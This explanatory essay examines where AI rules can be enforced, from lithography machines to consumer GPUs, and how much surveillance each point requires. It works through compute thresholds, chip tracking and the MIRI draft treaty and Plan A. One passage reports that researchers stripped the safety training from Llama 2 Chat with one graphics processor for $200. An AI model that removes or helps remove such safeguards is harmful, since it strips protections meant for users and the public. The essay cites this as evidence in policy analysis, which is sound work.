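# Where AI rules are enforced and how much surveillance they need

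## At which points can an AI rule be enforced?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants are the product of a long industrial chain. A few firms build the machines that other firms use to make computer chips. The chips go into data centers, where a developer uses them to produce an AI model. The public then gets the model as an online service or a file to download. Governments have begun to regulate this chain. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to produce. Every such rule needs a point where someone can check whether people comply and act if they don't.

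Some of these places are chokepoints, which are stages that a few actors control and almost everything must pass through. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues for putting rules there, and expects checks on the largest buyers of computing to barely burden ordinary consumers. The general thesis is that enforcing a rule at chokepoints requires far less invasive surveillance than enforcing it against everyone who owns a capable computer. The main doubt is whether enforcement can stay at the chokepoints. Anyone can copy a finished model, and home hardware keeps improving, so a rule first enforced at data centers may end up being enforced in people's homes.

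### From the lithography machine to the data center

Factories make chips by building circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. For most layers, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and the fineness of the pattern limits how many transistors fit on the chip. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV machines make this light by vaporizing drops of tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

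ASML may not remain the only maker of EUV machines. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, reported in July 2026 that China could neither make nor buy them but was launching its own version of an older type, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The reported plan was for five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027; ASML shipped 131 comparable ones in 2025. Reuters had also reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had built a prototype EUV system. Chipmakers can partly make up for the lack of EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, but this takes more steps and causes more defects. China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concede in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*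 (2025). ASML's monopoly is therefore a stronger chokepoint for the best AI chips than for AI chips in general.

Hardly any chip factories, or fabs, can make a leading AI chip. The trade association SEMI lists more than 1,600 fabs in its *World Fab Watch* (2026), including research and pilot lines, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* counts three companies that can still compete at the most advanced processes: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Of these, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that follows, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements. The fast memory that sits beside the logic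 comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Cost, difficulty and policy all keep these numbers low. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to use export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more countries, partly because inspectors would then have fewer facilities to watch.

Many of the firms that design AI chips don't own a chip factory. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures the AI industry, names five designers whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI computing power: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales now adds a sixth, Cambricon of China. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-center chips that would match their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3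 times as fast as an H100 on paper, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real performance can differ from the specification.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that chips Google designed provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a fifth of the world total. That is a larger share than the draft treaty suggests when it says Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. A rule on chip sales that bound only Nvidia would miss Google's chips.

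The chips then go into data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Its *Data Centers* covers 99 of them. The one with the most computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100s and draws more electricity than many cities.

The count of 99 data centers is the least certain figure in this part of the chain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In September it covered 44 percent with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Adding 13 sites raised coverage by about two points, while the world total also grew. Many of the missing sites are probably small, and Epoch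 AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share. Its separate list of AI chip clusters has more than 500 entries. Anyone who wanted to watch nearly all AI computing would have to visit hundreds of buildings, perhaps more.

There are far fewer data center owners than data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies held about 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. So a regulator who wrote to five head offices would reach more computing power than one who sent inspectors to every site in Epoch AI's database. This works only if the owners do not hide what they have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that focusing on data centers may be enough for a country policing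 its own companies. Between rival states, it favors tracking each chip from the factory onward, since a government could build a secret data center or split one job among several sites.

### From the training run to the personal device

Inside the data center a developer trains the model. The computers work through enormous quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs improve. The size of a training run is the total of arithmetic operations in it, and each operation is one FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP; newer models have probably taken more. An H100 can do at most 1.979×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a single chip would need

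5×10²⁶ ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5×10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 years. All of Colossus 2 would need two days. (Both figures assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak, which they do not in practice.) Arithmetic of this kind is the reason that frontier training, meaning runs at or near the largest scale of their time, happens in very few places.

Few organizations attempt the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* follows five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It omits Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the list would still be short with them included. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so an enforcer can check the same training run with either the developer or the cloud company.

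Data centers do much besides train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million operating H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for work other than frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions the systems that choose advertisements and posts at Google and Meta, AI features in web search, and cloud customers' projects. Someone who monitors data centers to find the largest training runs will therefore mostly be monitoring other work.

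The developers also use only part of their share for training. Inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests, needs computation too. Answering one request takes far less hardware than training the model, but inference continues for as long as people use the model.

Training produces a file of weights. Hardware is tangible, and a seller can withhold it, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share, and one person can use them without leaving less for the next. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Users of such a hosted service never hold the model, and an enforcer can still go to the developer or the data center. Other developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone may download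 and run.

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a model hub, a website that hosts weights for download. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Few other hubs matter. But a hub is a weaker chokepoint than a chip factory, because people who have downloaded a model can share copies without going back to the hub, while every chip of a given kind has to come from the factory.

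The next enforcement point after the hub is the user's own machine, and usually its consumer GPU, a graphics card sold mainly for games that can also run AI models and train small ones. By early 2024 Nvidia had counted more than 100 million Windows PCs and workstations with its RTX graphics chips. This is only a rough guide to how many people own capable hardware, because many of those machines have too little memory for a large model, all of them are much weaker than a data center, and the count leaves out AMD's cards and Apple's computers. Still, the number of actors rises from a handful of hubs to many millions of owners, with no stage of a few hundred or a few thousand in between where a regulator could enforce a rule.

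### What makes enforcement invasive

Invasiveness here covers how many people enforcement observes, how private the things it observes are, and how much coercion it uses. A rule can rate high on one of these and low on another, so counting actors is not enough to determine how invasive a rule is.

The first consideration is the number of people an enforcer learns something about, which may be much larger than the number of firms it deals with. An inspector at ASML learns about ASML and the chipmakers that buy from it. A cloud company is also a single firm, but its records describe everyone who rents its computers, and the logs of a chatbot service can describe everyone who has typed into it.

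It also matters whose premises are inspected. Fabs and data centers are places of business, and many already receive inspectors of some kind. A gaming computer is usually in someone's home, and inspecting its disk could expose photographs, letters and medical bills as well as any AI model.

Enforcement also varies in how much the enforcer can see, with roughly three levels. At the first, the enforcer sees only that an activity exists. Epoch AI, for example, finds data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, without learning anything about the work inside. At the second, the enforcer sees quantities. Heim and colleagues point out that data center operators can already tell how many chips a customer uses, of what type, at what times and with how much internet traffic. At the third, the enforcer sees content, such as the data in a training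 run or the question a user put to a chatbot. Quantities might be enough to enforce a rule about the size of training runs, but a rule about what people ask a model to do requires access to content.

Observation can be constant, or it can begin only when there is reason to suspect someone. *The Closing Window* suggests using on-site inspectors or tamper-proof cameras to make sure that nobody physically alters monitored chips. Such a camera runs all the time, while a police search under a warrant happens once, to one suspect. The search may still be more invasive, because it goes through somebody's home and the camera films a hall of machines. Invasiveness has several parts that a single score can't capture, so anyone comparing two rules has to specify in which respect one is less invasive.

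The point of enforcement also affects what can be done about people who refuse to comply. Upstream, an enforcer can often just withhold something they need. A chipmaker that cannot get lithography machines cannot expand, and a cloud provider can refuse service to a customer who will not give a name. *How to Catch a GPU* goes further and proposes halting production at any fab whose output inspectors cannot track, which is harsh but falls on a company. A graphics card owner who has already downloaded the weights needs nothing more from a supplier. The state can still use fines, confiscation and prosecution against that person, but it first has to find out what is on the machine.

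## Why would a rule enforced at a few points need less surveillance?

A state that cannot find every offender can put pressure on people the offenders need. Legal scholars developed this theory long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The wider debate was about accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and about employers who hire immigrants without permission to work. A company that wants to publish false accounts usually needs an accountant to approve them. If accountants face penalties for approving false accounts, the state can check the accountants instead of every company's books.

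Gatekeeping reduces how much the state has to observe, but total surveillance may grow, because the gatekeeper now has a reason to look harder at its clients. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines firms that have to inspect and discipline other businesses, and warns that a badly designed duty to do so creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Gatekeepers may also turn away innocent people to protect themselves. A bank that risks a fine for handling criminals' money can close the accounts of a whole group of customers because they look risky. Enforcement through a third party therefore reduces total surveillance only if the third party can do its job without examining everyone who comes to it.

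### The internet provider as gatekeeper

*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) lists five places where a government could stop illegal material on its way across the internet: the computer that supplies the material, that computer's internet service provider (ISP), the networks in the middle, the recipient's ISP, and the recipient's own computer. The two ends are poor places to enforce a rule if they belong to individuals. A company has a compliance department that notices new laws, but one of many people swapping songs may not believe they have broken any. Zittrain compares this to sales tax, which states collect fairly easily from merchants, while buyers who owe the equivalent tax on goods from another state rarely pay it. Prosecutors had to pursue recipients one at a time, so they mostly chose people in positions of special trust.

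The recipient's ISP looked like a more promising place to enforce a rule. It has equipment and assets within the government's reach, and ten ISPs had more than 66 percent of the American market by revenue at the end of 2000. A 2002 Pennsylvania law gave an ISP five business days to block child pornography after the state's attorney general notified it. The law did not require ISPs to monitor their customers, and on paper an ISP could comply with only a list of addresses to block, without anyone looking at what households were reading.

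One internet address often serves many people's pages. One of Pennsylvania's demands concerned a single user's page on terra.es, a Spanish host, and blocking the address would also have cut customers off from other users' pages. The ISP, WorldCom, got the host to remove the page instead. An ISP can block more precisely by checking which page each customer requests, or by searching the data for forbidden words, as Chinese ISPs began to do in 2002. Both methods can leave more permitted pages accessible, but they require the ISP to look more closely at what its customers do. A chokepoint keeps surveillance low only where the enforcer can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity by some outward sign.

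*A History of Online Gatekeeping* credits gatekeepers with allowing American law to regulate the internet lightly and still curb the worst harms. But Zittrain's 2003 paper warns that filtering could creep in without formal standards, and that tools ISPs develop to block child pornography would also help authoritarian governments censor.

### What makes computing power easy to police

Computing power is the visible sign of a training run's size. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating computing power on four properties, one of which is that large amounts are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before counting networking, storage and cooling, so its owner needs a big building, permits and a grid connection. Owners could still hide some data centers underground or inside other industrial plants.

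Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep other people from using them, by unplugging them if necessary. Even a hacker who gets in loses access once the owner notices. Published ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Computing power is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. Research talent matters to AI too, but there is no good way to measure it, and government attempts to control it would soon conflict with freedom of association and thought. The last property is that the supply chain is concentrated, since only a handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them.

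Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties. They rate a finished model high only on concentration, medium on excludability, and low on detectability and quantifiability. The high concentration rating makes sense for producing models, since few organizations can train a leading one, but it doesn't apply to possessing them, because a published model can be on any number of computers.

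They advise leaving small-scale computing, and chips not meant for AI, out of regulation. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A developer who rented enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have paid at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. An enforcer who regulates only training runs of that size or larger has no reason to look into anyone's home. Rules for small-scale computing would also be hard to enforce, because one copy of a model needs so little hardware that the authorities would struggle to find the computer running it.

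Some opponents of AI regulation accept much of this. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter article attacking the paper by Sastry and colleagues, agrees that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict without overriding individual rights, and that a full crackdown on AI would take orders of magnitude more force. It objects that Sastry and colleagues also want to restrict software and published models. The objection is only partly fair. They do expect some regulation of how models are deployed, but they call regulating every use neither feasible nor desirable, and they favor regulating development because copies are hard to find.

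The newsletter's other objection is that a state which registers something rarely stops there and will end up trying to control it. This is harder to answer. One of the paper's options is an international registry of AI chips, and the promise to leave small owners out is a policy choice that a later government could reverse by lowering the threshold.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented rules and rounded figures illustrates how the number of people under observation depends on the rule. It does not estimate what a real law would require.

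If causing the harm takes at least an amount *m* of a controlled good, and the world has *T* in total, then at most *T*/*m* parties can hold enough to cause it at the same time. If the enforcer can tell who they are, it never has to watch more than *T*/*m* parties.

Suppose a rule forbids unlicensed training runs as large as the one for Grok 4, about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and that an offender would be willing to wait a year for the result. An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed does about 1.87×10²² operations in a year. The offender therefore needs

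*m* = 5×10²⁶ ÷ 1.87×10²² ≈ 27,000 chips.

Epoch AI's rough figure for the end of 2025 was 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, which gives

*T*/*m* = 16,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 600 parties.

The true number would be much lower, because five companies own most of the chips. Renting does not raise the limit, since a chip busy with one customer's work can't do another's. If the rule instead covers something a person can do with a single graphics card, then *m* is one card, and the number of parties is the number of owners, which is many millions.

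The enforcer also has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. If the rule still works when 1.5 percent of the chips escape, for example, the enforcer has to account for 98.5 percent of them and can ignore the remaining 240,000. That is enough for 30,000 universities, start-ups and hobbyists to each own an eight-chip server without reporting it. A rule that tolerates some leakage can therefore leave small owners alone. But smugglers use up the same allowance, so the more chips they get, the fewer small owners the enforcer can ignore.

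Whether a leakage rate of 1.5 percent is tolerable depends on who ends up with the chips. The 240,000 escaped chips are about nine times the 27,000 needed for one forbidden training run in a year, so a group that collected them all could carry out nine such runs in that time, or one run nine times as large. The rule works only if the escaped chips stay scattered, or if runs below roughly 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP are not dangerous. To judge whether it would work, the enforcer therefore needs to know the size of the largest secret hoard as well as the leakage rate.

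A file behaves differently. Suppose a rule fails if a single copy of a model's weights gets out, that 1,000 parties hold the file, and that each has an independent 1.5 percent chance of letting it escape during the year. If the same 1,000 parties held equal shares of the world's chips, those odds would cost the enforcer 1.5 percent of the chips on average, which is the leakage that the chip rule allows. The chance that no copy of the file escapes is

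0.985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003,

or less than one in three million. Even with only ten holders, there would be a 14 percent chance of an escape within the year.

A state can enforce a zero-tolerance rule without mass surveillance as long as only a few companies hold the model file, because it can inspect those companies very strictly and ignore everyone else. Once a copy is public, the state would have to watch everyone whose computer could store or run it, so it must either search those computers or give up the rule.

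### The comparison with controlled medicines

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues from a familiar kind of regulation. He defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together by tracking AI chips, against critics who had called it Orwellian.

Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a regulation from the damage done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who want cocaine. Enforcing the ban also brought unannounced police raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports, and the ban led to drug cartels. People who fear a surveillance state are thinking of this indirect damage.

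America's rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall have required much less surveillance, in Alexander's view. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections. Most people never notice the system, and it has not made the drugs expensive. A month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Alexander argues that AI chips should be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. The essay's guess is that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and would make the AI chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95 percent of American industries, up from about 50 percent. The 95 percent figure is uncertain. Alexander first estimated 75 percent, and the higher figure also reflects the opinions of a chip expert and an AI model.

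Alexander admits that the medicine rules are a heavy burden on doctors and patients. Doctors fill out extra forms and argue with pharmacists, patients frequently miss prescriptions because something goes wrong, and there are occasional severe shortages. The rules impose these burdens without surveillance, on people whom no inspector ever visits. Chip rules could similarly burden a small company that has to wait for computing power because a supplier's paperwork is late.

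The prescription databases are a more serious problem for the comparison. By Alexander's own account, a pharmacy has to enter each sale of a controlled medicine into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system therefore observes a great many patients, even though it uses little force against them. Yet Alexander claims that most people who weren't Xanax factories "weren't affected in any way". That may be true of most people, but patients are affected, because a record that someone takes Xanax or Adderall can reveal a psychiatric diagnosis, which is highly private.

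Under the model, regulators follow these medicines all the way to the patient because the smallest amount that matters is tiny. One person can misuse an ordinary supply or collect prescriptions from several doctors, and an inspector at the factory would never see this. Nobody can do frontier training with a few chips, so a rule confined to frontier training should need less surveillance than the medicine rules do. But the comparison with medicines understates the surveillance needed for a rule about what individuals ask an AI model to do. Such a rule would need something like the pharmacy's records, kept on the chatbot's users instead of patients.

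### When the argument holds

The United States controls both cocaine and Xanax, and people misuse both, but cocaine has led to far more coercive policing. One reason is that cocaine producers never register with anyone, so the police look for the drug on streets and at airports. Enforcement at a few points works only if the good is hard to make elsewhere. The best AI chips meet this condition for now, but stricter enforcement will lead other countries to invest more in getting around it. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement.

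The good must also be hard to copy, as chips are and model weights are not. Plan A would avoid this problem by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030, so that there would be no new weights to copy. Alexander stresses that this would not involve searching for existing models, since people would lack new ones only because no company would train them. This reasoning is sound for new models, but the ban cannot help with a dangerous model that is already public when it begins.

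Finally, the good has to be harmless in small amounts, which is the most doubtful of the conditions for AI. AlphaFold 2, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Because of fears about biological weapons, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. In the illustrative model, five or six H100s can perform that many operations in a year, so the maximum number of parties that could be training at this scale rises from 600 to about 3 million. Changing an existing model can take even less computing. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one graphics processor and $200.

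Someone who thinks the main dangers come from the largest models can accept all this and still favor enforcement at data centers. Someone who worries more about small biological models, or about altered copies of public ones, needs a rule that reaches far more people. They may therefore disagree about how much surveillance AI safety requires even if they agree about how enforcement works. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on computing power could not reliably reach the hardware that small models need, and that regulating those models will require other methods.

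## How would limits on frontier training be enforced?

Nobody outside a data center can see how many operations a training run has taken, so an enforcer has to work out the total from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and what they were doing. Enforcement therefore begins in the chip factory, long before any training starts.

Two proposals describe the enforcement procedure from start to finish. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require international approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum, and training DeepSeek-V3,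 a much smaller Chinese effort, took three times the maximum.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China set a joint limit on what AI systems can do, rather than on the number of training operations, and raise it gradually. The group's *AI 2040* sets the agreement in 2029 and presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

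### From the factory to the buyer

Under the MIRI draft, an international inspectorate would register and monitor the plants that make AI chips, including the fabs for logic and high-bandwidth memory and the plants that test, package and assemble the parts. Like *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft would halt production at plants whose output inspectors cannot track. In Plan A's simpler version, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments tell the chip designers and fabs to supply only licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check.

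At this stage, inspectors would observe factory managers and their staff, and would mainly learn how many AI chips leave the building. They could ignore any phone chips made at the same fab, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. A 1987 missile treaty offers a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors wait outside certain former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left. Chip inspectors would have to look more closely, because it is harder to tell what a chip does from the outside than to recognize a missile.

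The next step is to record who buys each chip. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before AI chips change hands or move, and the inspectorate must approve the transfer. By default, it approves transfers within member countries and refuses all others. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so that nobody can report chips as scrap and then repair them.

These records show an inspector which companies are expanding and how fast, which is commercially valuable but reveals little about anyone's private life. The records could also include some individuals. MIRI's researchers want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone is assembling a large cluster from small purchases. They decided against registering every such chip because they expect few to be left over once inspectors have catalogued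 the clusters.

### Finding the chips already sold

Millions of AI chips were sold before any such system existed. Both plans would trace those chips through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers, and both rely on the largest data centers being too big to hide. The MIRI draft adds satellite images, electricity data, interviews with the technicians who build and maintain data centers, and a legal duty to report clusters.

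Its timetable depends on the size of the cluster. The times to reach each threshold assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
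| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time the cluster could complete a forbidden training run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so inspectors would have to be on site when the treaty took effect.

The methods also become more invasive as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding 10,000 chips and give them no role in finding 100. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the methods they rate highest for domestic authorities include surveillance of the black market and sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Sales records become only somewhat useful. This is much closer to drug policing than to factory inspection, although there are fewer possible targets because 16 H100s cost about $500,000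 in 2025. The draft also offers the gentler method of paying owners to bring their chips in.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to find, because a sales record shows only the official buyer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. MIRI's researchers estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have already been smuggled there.

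These figures make it hard to accept Plan A's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were each as fast as an H100, they would be 2.8 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Investigators who found every chip except these would still miss the target. The estimate is more plausible for 2029, when the total stock will probably be much larger and many of the smuggled chips will be obsolete. Even then, it depends on how well investigators can break up smuggling networks, and sales records will not help much with that.

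### Inside the data center

Once governments have located the chips, they have to keep track of them. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would have to update this register at least every 90 days. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would keep ownership of their chips but have to move them into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Plan A would likewise put almost all chips in licensed data centers, called "whitesites", which each country's auditors could inspect.

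The MIRI draft also allows short-notice inspections of unregistered sites. A government would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and during that time foreign officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. This would be the most coercive part of the system for those people, but a country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. Routine inspection is already normal in some American industries. Nuclear power plants each have two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector on site.

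*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways to check where chips are: visits by inspectors, which could begin immediately, and chips that report their own location. Neither method reveals what the chips are doing. Enforcing a limit on training requires either distinguishing training from inference or stopping both.

One way to enforce limits on frontier training is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer requests, so inspectors could install slow cables that leave a data center able to run models but not train them. They would not need to read any code or data. The method is weaker against reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results, because much of the computation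 goes into producing answers and so looks like answering requests.

Alternatively, the operator could declare what each chip has been doing, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to check that the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this method on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, using devices that tap the network traffic. Amodo builds such hardware, so it stands to gain if the method is adopted. Rerunning a job requires its inputs, which for a chatbot are its users' messages.

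Sources disagree about how close these tools are to being ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could verify how computing is divided between training and inference, either now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. The MIRI draft does not depend on these forecasts, because it requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Turning off a data center exposes nobody's data, but it also stops all the permitted work there.

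A third approach is closer to financial auditing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how much of their computing goes to research and how much to serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the log behind these reports, which would record the type of work, the type of chip, the hours of chip time, the model and the user for each entry. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent.

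An audit error of 6 percent would let a company with a million H100-equivalents misreport the work of 60,000 of them. At 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed, those 60,000 could complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. Audits this accurate could show whether a company had moved most of its computing away from research, but they could not enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

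### Comparing the run with the threshold

When a developer declares a training run, it is easy to compare the total compute used with the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. The Act relies on the developer to report the total.

The MIRI draft goes much further for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run starts, the developer must report the expected number of operations and give inspectors access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing. They can later ask for copies of the unfinished model, and the inspectorate can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

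A rule that limits the size of a training run does not need most of this. Inspectors would read the code because the draft also restricts research into better training methods, so they have to check that the developer uses only approved techniques. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the training data may contain medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The draft therefore requires a log of who looks at the data and forbids inspectors from taking storage devices away. Even with these safeguards, inspections could expose information about anyone who appears in the data, whereas the system up to this point observes only companies.

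### What sixteen chips can do

Owners of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents escape nearly all of this. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might use 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them produce

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

or about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year. They would need five years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and 50 percent utilization. On either assumption, someone who wanted to train a forbidden model from scratch would find 16 chips impractical, and the enforcer has little reason to look for them.

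Sixteen chips can cross the lower thresholds much sooner. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in 18 days, or in about a week on MIRI's assumptions. The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training on models that existed before the treaty. The chips would reach that limit in six months, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore download an open-weight model and modify it beyond the legal limit within a year. The limit on cluster size does much less to enforce the ban on modifying old models than the ban on training large new ones.

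Owners could also combine their clusters. Five groups of 16 chips in five buildings would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year, at a cost of about $2.5 million in 2025 prices, if they lost no speed by working together, though in practice slow internet connections would reduce their efficiency somewhat. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are. But an enforcer would have to link five sites that each look legal, probably through an informant or by examining internet traffic.

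The 16-chip rule would not affect an ordinary owner of a gaming computer, but it could affect a university department or a start-up. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but three in one building exceed it, and the owner would have to register them and probably move them to a monitored facility. The limit is on total performance, so it allows fewer chips as they get faster. Eight of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, would already exceed it. MIRI's researchers say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would affect more small owners.

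### How much hidden computing is too much?

The two plans would need very different amounts of searching, because one could still work with more hidden computing than the other. Chinese companies' 5 percent share of the world total comes to around 800,000 H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. If China hid 1.5 percent of these, or 12,000, the hidden chips could perform about 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed.

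This would be a disaster under the MIRI draft, because the hidden chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than two days and do more than 200 times that much training in a year. The same chips would be much less alarming under Plan A, because they would need more than two years to match the Grok 4 run of 2025, while monitored companies in both countries continued to build better models. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

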